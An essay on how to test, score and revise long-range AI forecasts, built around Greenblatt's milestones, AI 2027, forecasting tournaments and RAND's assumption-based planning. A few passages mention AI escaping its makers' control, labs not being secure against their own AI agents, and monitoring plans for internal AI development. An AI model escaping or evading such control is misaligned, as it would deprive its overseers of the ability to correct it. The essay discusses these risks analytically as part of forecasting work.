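A forecaster can make a distant prediction easier to test by also predicting what should happen first. In March 2025 Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, meaning AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. It published few intermediate predictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did predict that AI would be writing 90% of code by about September 2025, but Greenblatt argues in a Redwood Research post that the share of code written by AI is hard to interpret. AI was probably writing most of Anthropic's committed code by late 2025,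 yet staff thought it made them only 20% to 40% faster.

So Greenblatt worked out a set of milestones himself. He assumed that powerful AI would arrive in March 2027 and used AI 2027's path as a guide. He judged that AI in October 2025 matched the story's June 2025, and that powerful AI matched a point in the story's September 2027. That meant fitting 27 months of the story into 17 real months, so each stage could take only about 60% as long. His timeline for Anthropic's forecast ran as follows:

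| Date | Speedup of research engineers | What AI can do inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 | Roughly the ability of the time |
| March 2026 | 1.8 | Most tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 | Most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | – | All or nearly all research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | All or nearly all AI research |
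| March 2027 | – | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look like the March 2026 row, with a speedup of about 1.75. The two forecasts therefore differed clearly within months, although the event they concerned was more than a year away.

He also published how he would respond. If the milestones were still being met in June 2026, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15%. This implies a likelihood ratio of:

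(0.15 / 0.85) / (0.06 / 0.94) ≈ 2.8

That ratio is modest for a run of very demanding successes. Greenblatt thought powerful AI might arrive one to four years after engineering was automated, and early speedups are poor evidence about that gap. Because he gave the numbers beforehand, readers can check whether he later treats the evidence differently.

The milestones could have been informative, but they turned out to be hard to check. In 2026, Anthropic's staff put their coding uplift at 4 on average in April, and Kokotajlo put it at 2 in August. The June milestone of almost 3 lies between these estimates, and coding is only part of research engineering. The time horizon is also hard to check. Greenblatt halved METR's figures to estimate the length of tasks that AI could do inside a company. Halving the 12-hour horizon that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 gives 6 hours, which is close to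 the one-day milestone for March 2026 and far ahead of his own forecast. But METR's uncertainty interval, also halved, runs from under 3 hours to 33.

Another weakness of milestones written by an outsider is that they may rest on assumptions the forecaster doesn't share. Greenblatt assumed that progress would be fairly smooth. If Anthropic was expecting a sudden breakthrough, it could miss several of his milestones and still be right. Anthropic also never agreed to them. Milestones from the original forecaster would be a fairer test.

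### Searching for informative questions

Greenblatt started from one forecast and worked backwards. Conditional trees apply the same idea to a disagreement among many experts. An interviewer asks an expert about a distant outcome, then asks which event in the next few years would most change the expert's probability of it. The interviewer then asks what would matter most after that if the event happened, and what would matter most if it did not. The answers form a tree of dated questions.

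For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues used interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) to write 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much learning the answer to each would change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. By these estimates, among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites.

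To compare questions, the researchers needed a score for the value of information, which measures how much a person can expect to learn from an answer. If p is the probability of the distant claim now, a simple version of such a score is:

value = P(yes) × (p after yes − p)² + P(no) × (p after no − p)²

This is the same average movement that Augenblick and Rabin measure, so for a rational forecaster it equals the expected fall in p(1 − p). The next table applies it to a claim with a 20% probability.

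| Chance of a yes if the claim is true, and if it is false | Claim after yes | Claim after no | Expected fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 23% | 16% | 0.7% |
| 0.6 and 0.1 | 60% | 10% | 25% |
| 0.05 and 0.001 | 93% | 19% | 3.6% |

A yes to the last question would be nearly decisive, with a likelihood ratio of 50, but it has only about a 1% chance, so the question is worth much less than the one above it. A dramatic event such as an AI escaping its makers' control may therefore be a poor thing to wait for, even if it would change everybody's mind.

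The score depends on people's guesses about how they would react, and they may react differently when the time comes. Eight forecasters is also a small group. The method can find questions that these forecasters consider informative, but it can't show that the answers are connected with extinction in 2100.

J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed a related method in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020. Planners write several contrasting scenarios, each with a cluster of short-term questions whose answers would be early signs of that scenario. Forecasters estimate the answers before they are known, so planners can see which future is becoming more likely while there is still time to prepare. Asking several questions about each scenario also helps planners avoid reading too much into one odd result.

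A cluster for AI 2027 and *AI as Normal Technology* might look like this. The probabilities are invented.

| Question for the end of 2027 | Chance of a yes if AI 2027 is right | Chance of a yes if AI is normal technology | Ratio after yes | Ratio after no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI beat experts on most benchmarks from 2025? | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.67 |
| Is AI research still speeding up a year after AI took over most coding? | 0.6 | 0.15 | 4 | 0.47 |
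| Has a leading AI company stopped hiring research engineers? | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | 0.63 |
| Can AI book flights as reliably as a travel agent? | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.75 |

If the answers are yes, yes, no and no, the combined ratio is about 2.2, assuming the questions are independent within each scenario. A single impressive speedup in AI research would therefore be much less convincing if AI companies were still hiring engineers. But hiring may respond too slowly to be useful, as Toner and colleagues point out.

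Better tests of real work could sharpen such a cluster. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. The agent made two errors, and a person had to step in for one of them. This kind of test comes closer than a benchmark to measuring the everyday reliability that the two groups disagree about. But it measures what AI can do when researchers set it a task, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is about how slowly society puts such abilities to use.

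### Can a good record stand in for early evidence?

If early events fit two views of the distant future equally well, readers might trust whichever forecasters have the better record. Few records exist for forecasts of ten years or more. According to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, one reason is that past forecasts were often too vague to score.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scores a rare set of long-range forecasts. Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 which countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. All the outcomes were known by 2022.

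The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. The skill score in the last column compares each group with someone whose forecast probability was always the frequency at which the events actually occurred.

| Topic | Forecasters | Average Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
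| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 0.034 | 0.56 |
| Nuclear weapons | Others | 0.057 | 0.25 |
| Borders | Specialists | 0.097 | 0.24 |
| Borders | Others | 0.092 | 0.28 |

Nobody could have known those frequencies in advance, so even the lower scores are respectable. But specialist knowledge helped only with nuclear weapons. In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock and colleagues measured how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a change that happened than to one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5. Nuclear specialists scored 0.98 on five-year forecasts and 0.97 on 25-year forecasts, while non-specialists fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both specialists and non-specialists fell from about 0.86 to 0.75.

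These results are less certain than they look because only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers. On average, the specialists gave India, Pakistan and North Korea a 71% to 75% chance over 25 years, while the others gave them 51% to 54%. But the specialists also gave Iran a 52% chance, and Iran did not test a weapon. Tetlock and colleagues note that if Iran had tested one and set off a chain of proliferation in the region, the specialists' advantage would have vanished. The forecasters also worked in a hurry and had to round their answers to the nearest tenth, so 65% of the answers were zero.

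The study shows that forecasting 25 years ahead is possible for some subjects. The researchers chose slow-moving ones, in which fewer than a quarter of cases would change. Forecasters could see which states already had weapons programmes and learn from earlier cases how such programmes end. An AI takeoff would be fast and has no precedent, so the specialists' success is little reason to trust AI experts' forecasts of one.

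Even without waiting for results, readers can check whether a forecaster's near and distant probabilities fit together. If an event has the same independent chance f each year, its chance of happening within T years is:

1 − (1 − f)^T

A 10% yearly chance of a takeoff implies a chance of about 65% over ten years. Someone who accepts the yearly figure but gives 20% for the decade has contradicted themselves, unless they expect the yearly chance to fall. A coherent forecast can still be badly wrong, so checking for contradictions rules out only some bad forecasts.

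A larger study tried to connect short-term accuracy with views about the distant future. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts between June and October 2022 and explained their reasoning to persuade each other. The 172 questions covered AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, with dates as late as 2100. By the end, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

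By mid-2025, 38 short-term questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* explains that the organisers wanted to know whether short-term accuracy was linked to long-term views. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, so their records give no reason to prefer 3% to 0.38%, or the reverse. The AI Digest survey that Epoch AI analysed also found similar accuracy among people with short and long timelines.

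Forecasters who tied overall could still differ in how well they predict AI. The 38 questions also covered renewable energy, carbon capture and weapons, and a forecaster who is good at one subject may be poor at another. In Todd's comparison, people with excellent records on world events did worst on AI. The most relevant record would be on questions about AI speeding up AI research, but hardly anyone has a long record on those.

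### Scoring questions that nobody can resolve

Organisers can't pay forecasters for accuracy about 2100, and nobody would be alive to be paid for correctly predicting human extinction. Without a reward, people may answer carelessly or exaggerate. Organisers can still reward effort through reciprocal scoring, in which they put skilled forecasters into separate groups and pay each person for predicting another group's median forecast. If participants believe that the others are thinking carefully and have similar information, their best strategy is to work out the most reasonable answer.

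Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). On questions that resolved, forecasters paid this way were about as accurate as those paid by ordinary scoring. The 2022 tournament also used the method for questions about the distant future.

Its weakness is that it rewards agreement, whether or not the agreed answer is right. Suppose a forecaster has good reason to think a takeoff has a 30% chance, but expects the other group's median to be 5%. The forecaster scores best by answering 5%, which keeps their information out of the result. The organisers' choice of the other group also affects which answer scores best. In the 2022 tournament, the best-scoring answer on extinction by AI would have been about eight times as high for someone predicting the experts as for someone predicting the superforecasters.

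The results on resolvable questions offer limited reassurance about this. Skilled people who follow the same news can usually guess what their peers will conclude about the next few months, and the outcome soon shows whether they shared a mistake. But if they share a mistake about whether AI can keep speeding up its own development, they could keep getting high scores until the takeoff either happens or fails to happen.

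## How is a scenario rewritten, and when should it be dropped?

When some of a scenario's predictions fail, forecasters who keep the scenario have to rewrite it claim by claim, because changing one event can remove the reason for a later one. In AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 partly because a Chinese rival is only a few months behind. If the writer removes that rival, they also have to explain the vote differently or change its result.

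### A procedure for rewriting

1. List the dated claims, and beside each one write the claims and assumptions it depends on.
2. Mark each claim as holding, late, wrong or untested.
3. Keep the claims that hold, re-date the late ones, and replace or remove the wrong ones.
4. Recheck everything that depends on a changed claim, starting with the earliest event.
5. If good evidence points both ways, write a branch for each possibility.
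6. Save the old version, with the date and the reason for each change.

An event that will never happen looks late at first, so a wrong claim is easy to mistake for a late one. Anyone who re-dates a claim should name a cause that is still at work and set a new deadline. If a claim is wrong and nothing else in the scenario depends on it, the writer can delete it. Otherwise the writer has to replace it with one that leads to the same later events, or rewrite those events too.

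Some parts of a scenario take much more work to revise than others. Lifland told AXRP that the computing figures in AI 2027 were easy to adjust, but that new takeoff dates would have meant rewriting much of the story. Authors may therefore be tempted to correct the figures and leave the plot alone, even when the plot no longer fits the new figures.

Each independent two-way branch also doubles the number of stories to write, so three branches produce eight. A branch is therefore worth writing only if later events differ between its two sides.

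The AI 2027 team has mostly added dated notes instead of overwriting old text. Without such records, readers could mistake a late correction for a good forecast. In November 2025 the team added a note to *AI 2027* about the meaning of its title year and left the story unchanged. AI Futures Project also kept its February grade of 65% and added a note in July with the newer figure of 75%. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the new model, gives the main reason for the model's later dates.

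### Five claims from AI 2027

The table applies the procedure to the evidence available in November 2026.

| Claim | Status | Change to the story | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI automates much of coding in early 2026 and speeds up research | Coding holds; the evidence on research is split | Keep the coding and add a branch for research | The dates of all four milestones |
| OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months | Wrong for 2025 | Replace it with several companies close together | The committee's vote; who is able to slow down |
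| China pools its AI companies by mid-2026 | Probably wrong | Replace it with separate Chinese companies | The theft of Agent-2; the arms race; the US–China deal |
| AI revenue grows very fast | Holding or ahead | Keep it and update the figures | Later computing budgets |
| Public concern about AI rises | Behind the forecast | Re-date it | The reaction to the leaked memo; the chance of regulation |

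The race between companies and countries depends on OpenBrain's lead and on China, but the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research hardly depends on either. A writer can therefore change the story's politics without changing when the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives, unless the new politics lead someone to slow AI down.

The scenario was largely right about coding in early 2026, but it also predicted faster AI research, and the evidence for that conflicts. Based on METR's report, Lifland and colleagues judge that AI-driven acceleration is ahead of the scenario. However, the OpenAI data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* show that AI's performance on real research tasks is behind it.

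In a fast branch, METR's estimate for Anthropic is right and the milestones stay in 2027. In a slow branch, AI writes most of the code, but messy, poorly specified work holds research back and delays the later milestones by years. Anthropic could help readers choose between the branches by publishing data on real tasks that is as detailed as OpenAI's. If AI had hardly improved at those tasks while its test scores were rising faster than before, the slow branch would become more likely.

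In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain uses a lead of a few months to switch to a safer way of building AI. With a lead of two months or less, it would probably fall behind other American companies if it switched alone. The rewritten scenario therefore needs an agreement among several companies, or a government that makes all of them slow down. Spies would also have several companies to target.

The feedback could later restore the lead. Suppose that one company is two months ahead and then progresses at 1.9 times its rivals' speed for half a year. Measured in months of the rivals' progress, its lead becomes:

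2 + 6 × 0.9 = 7.4

That is back within the original range of three to nine months. METR studied only Anthropic, so this example may not apply if other companies have sped up too.

**China.** It seems better to have China's companies compete separately and stay close behind the American ones than to give a later date for pooling their resources. The authors know of no sign that the pooling has begun, so a new date would only extend the deadline. There is some reason to call the claim late, though, because in Astral Codex Ten's summary of the story, China starts to take AI seriously around early 2027.

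The theft of Agent-2 can stay in the story as an untested claim. Lifland told AXRP that China steals the model because American AI is close to automating coding, and this motive doesn't require a national project. The theft may even be easier than in the story, where OpenBrain's security is good enough to stop criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees. In August the forecasters doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached that level, since neither was yet secure against its own AI agents. But the theft would also matter less. In the story it brings China from well behind to nearly level, whereas actual Chinese models were already only about four months behind by one index.

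If a company earns more revenue than the scenario predicted, it can buy more computing power, so the writer should raise the company's later budgets unless a chip shortage limits what it can buy. Higher revenue is weak evidence about how strongly AI speeds up research, so it gives little reason to prefer the scenario's fast branch.

**Public concern.** In the story, a leaked memo puts pressure on the committee in October 2027. If few people care about AI by then, the leak will have less effect, unless it creates that concern. According to CFG, a public backlash makes an international agreement, or an end to the building of ever larger models, more likely. Less concern therefore makes the slowdown ending less likely but doesn't change the technical milestones. If the forecasters switch to another measure of concern, they should keep reporting the old one so that readers can still see that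 the original prediction failed.

### Assumption-based planning

A rewritten scenario is more plausible, but decision-makers also need to know which errors in it would ruin their plans. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed assumption-based planning for this purpose for the US Army. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) explain that military planners usually extrapolated current trends to a most likely future. This was reasonable during the Cold War but risky once the Soviet empire had collapsed.

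RAND's method starts from an existing plan and looks for the assumptions beneath it. James Dewar's later book of the same title calls an assumption load-bearing if the plan's success rests heavily on it. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could break it within the period that the plan covers. For each assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable, planners define three things:

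- **Signposts** are events or thresholds, named in advance, that would show the assumption weakening.
- **Shaping actions** make the assumption more likely to hold.
- **Hedging actions** prepare for its failure.

In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar uses the example of a romantic dinner on a restaurant's patio. A forecast of rain is a signpost. Reserving a table and having an unreliable car repaired are shaping actions. Asking a neighbour today whether you could borrow their car on Friday is a hedging action. The most dangerous assumption may be an unstated one, such as that the guest likes seafood.

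To find plausible threats to the Army's plans, the RAND team asked 16 experts to imagine waking after a 30-year sleep and having to guess the Army's role. They could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world. Their questions showed what they thought might change, such as whether the United States still acted as the world's policeman. The team wanted to find possible changes, without predicting which would happen. Dewar and colleagues point out that planners would not have considered the disappearance of the Soviet threat the most plausible reason for the Army to leave Europe.

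A good signpost is clear and hard to fake. The RAND team found that signs of new technology, such as weapons demonstrations, are fairly clear but can be faked, while political signs are hard to fake but seldom clear. For example, the team considered a future in which the United Nations takes over peacekeeping from the United States, and decided that one UN intervention would not show this had happened. Similarly, a merger between two Chinese AI companies would not show that China was nationalising AI.

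Even a precise threshold can be hard to measure. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes a threshold Anthropic has set for itself, which it reaches when its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. METR's broad estimate is that the pace has doubled. If AI caused 80% of the extra speed, as METR guessed, that estimate implies that AI's own contribution was a speedup of about 1.8 times, but anything from 1.2 to 2.6 is plausible, so nobody can say with confidence whether Anthropic has passed the threshold.

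### What planning adds to probabilities

Planners can't act against every possible failure at once. To decide whether an action can wait, Dewar and colleagues ask how soon the assumption could fail, how much warning planners would get, and how long the action takes to work. Suppose a government needs 18 months to build a team that can test advanced AI, and assumes that nobody will automate AI research before 2029. If the best signpost would appear only six months before automation, the government can't safely wait for it before starting to build the team.

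A probability tells the government whether this hedge is worth its cost. If the team costs $2 million and would prevent $30 million of damage should automation come early, starting now pays off if the chance of early automation is above:

2 / 30 ≈ 7%

An official whose estimate rises from 20% to 60% after reading METR's report has made a large revision but doesn't need to change the decision, while one whose estimate rises from 3% to 20% does need to. Assumption-based planning therefore helps planners see which revisions matter, and it can uncover assumptions that nobody had thought to give a probability. But it has no rule for how far to revise a belief after seeing a signpost, so planners still need Bayes' rule.

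The best-known success the RAND team describes is Shell's, which the strategist Peter Schwartz recounts in a book. Shell was considering an expensive platform for the Troll gas field off Norway. The project relied on gas prices staying high, which depended partly on European countries limiting Soviet gas to 35% of their markets. Shell's planners imagined a reforming Soviet Union that sold Europe much more gas, and named politicians who might lead the reforms, including Mikhail Gorbachev. As hedges, Shell cut the platform's cost and refused to buy other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices fell, it bought reserves at half the price of six months earlier.

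This example is a single success, reported after the fact. Dewar and colleagues concede that no short-term result can prove a planning method works, and propose judging theirs by whether planners find it useful. That test is lenient, because planners may like a method that doesn't improve their decisions.

### When to stop repairing

Some failures end a plan whatever else goes right. In Dewar's example, good weather is no help if the guest declines the invitation. AI 2027's story depends in the same way on its core claim that automating AI research speeds up AI progress. If AI did nearly all the coding and research at a leading company for a year, and progress was no faster than before, the later events in the story would have no cause. A writer could reuse the theft or the leaked memo in another story, but giving the takeoff a new date would be pointless.

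More often, the core claim loses support gradually. Lakatos's test for telling a repair from an excuse applies here, since a writer who only postpones events is predicting nothing new. In the earlier example of a claim that might be right but early, one missed deadline lowered its probability from 60% to 44%. If the writer keeps setting new deadlines, each with the same chances of being met (50% if the claim is true and 5% if it is false), the probability keeps falling:

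| Deadlines missed | Probability of the core claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 18% |

A writer who has set a third new date and still gives the scenario's core claim a 60% chance has stopped learning from the misses. It helps to decide before the first deadline when to drop the scenario as a main forecast, for example once the probability of its core claim falls below 20%.

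A change of policy can also end a scenario without showing that it was wrong. If the United States and China agreed to limit the computing power used to train AI, they would remove a condition that AI 2027's takeoff depends on. The writer should then mark the takeoff as untested and start a new scenario from the agreement.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows AI down

Until August 2026, the AI 2027 team had not made clear whether it was forecasting what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. Its supporting documents implied that the dates allowed for political delays, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. The forecasters then agreed to assume no deliberate slowdown. The November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 has a similar condition.

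An invented example shows how much this condition matters. Out of 100 possible futures, 50 have fast technical progress and would produce a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody intervened. The other 50 have slower progress and would not produce one that year. Fast progress alarms people, so someone slows AI down in 30 of the fast futures but in only 5 of the slow ones. In those 30 fast futures, the slowdown delays the milestone past 2027.

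| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Would the milestone arrive in 2027 if nobody were to slow AI down? | 50% |
| How often does it arrive in the 65 futures where nobody does? | 20 of 65, or 31% |
| How often does it arrive overall? | 20% |

The forecasts are most naturally read as predicting what would happen if nobody slowed AI down, but graders can only check them in futures where nobody did. Slowdowns remove many of the futures in which AI was moving fastest, so a correct 50% forecast would come true in only 31% of the remaining futures and look overconfident.

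Forecasters may also help cause the slowdown. Mowshowitz quotes Lifland and colleagues calling it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow frontier AI development if a Superhuman AI Researcher is coming in 2027. If companies follow that advice, the milestone will probably not arrive in 2027, and nobody will be able to tell from its absence whether the forecast was right. A forecast could also help bring about what it describes if readers in government conclude that they are in a race they must win.

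Graders can still check such a forecast's predictions up to the slowdown, and find out whether the people who slowed AI down were responding to the forecast or to something else. Forecasters can help by defining in advance what counts as a "substantial" slowdown. A government limit on computing should count, but a one-month delay to a single product hardly should. Forecasters can also publish separate dates for futures with and without a slowdown. The AI Futures Model now explicitly simulates the training of the leading AI, partly so that users can estimate the effects of policies that restrict computing.

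### A new story, or several at once

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, published a new scenario, *AI 2040*, instead of rewriting the old one. It describes what the team thinks should happen, not what it expects. In the story, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on Astral Codex Ten, calls the scenario a wish list. Tremlett (2026), a forum thread also titled *AI 2040*, names Greenblatt as one of the scenario's authors, along with Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland, Dean and Halstead.

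AI 2040 is a plan and did not predict such a deal, so it will not have failed as a prediction if the governments never make one. Readers can still look for the assumptions it depends on. One commenter on the announcement thought the plan's political assumptions had been left unstated. In this commenter's reading, American leaders have to accept the AI safety community's view of superintelligence and China by 2028, and the scenario leaves out the possibility that the government simply takes over the AI companies.

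Within four months, the 2030 date was also in doubt, because the forecasters by then expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If they are right, a plan that relies on leaders changing their minds by 2028 may start too late. Mowshowitz argues that a plan must be workable in the time 2027 allows and have a fallback in case the crucial events come later.

Starting a new story takes a lot of work. AI Futures Project spent most of its time for about a year on AI 2040. A new story also has no record of hits and misses, so readers have less to judge it by. Rewriting takes less work and keeps the existing scenario's record, but authors who revise their own plot may keep too much of it. Rewriting suits a scenario whose core claim still stands and whose errors are mostly local, like the missing lead in AI 2027. A new story makes more sense if the core claim has failed or if the authors want to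 recommend something instead of predicting it.

Planners who keep several scenarios in parallel don't have to rewrite everything when one becomes unlikely. CFG prepared its set of scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025 and had to keep revising it as AI changed. It began with 25 questions and cut them to nine, dropping those that were mainly causes or effects of others. This made the work manageable, because each extra yes/no question doubles the number of combinations of answers. CFG then discarded unsuitable pairs of answers, such as an escalating US–China race without automated AI research. Each discarded pair removes up to 128 of the 512 combinations.

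CFG sorts the resulting five scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how few developers control the most advanced systems. In one of them, "The Plateau", models still make mistakes in basic reasoning in 2026. Planners may want to keep that scenario even after fast progress has made it unlikely, to test whether their plans would still work if AI slowed down. Ruling out four of the scenarios doesn't show that the fifth will happen, because the five don't cover every possibility. For example, CFG left out a future with powerful open models that nobody misuses, "not because it is unlikely" but because cases of misuse mattered more for policy.

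Writers who disagree could divide the work of writing parallel stories. *AI 2027* announced a plan to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. A sceptic has more reason than its authors to write a convincing story of slow progress. If that story gave dates and numbers for the same events, graders could compare the two scenarios as events unfolded.
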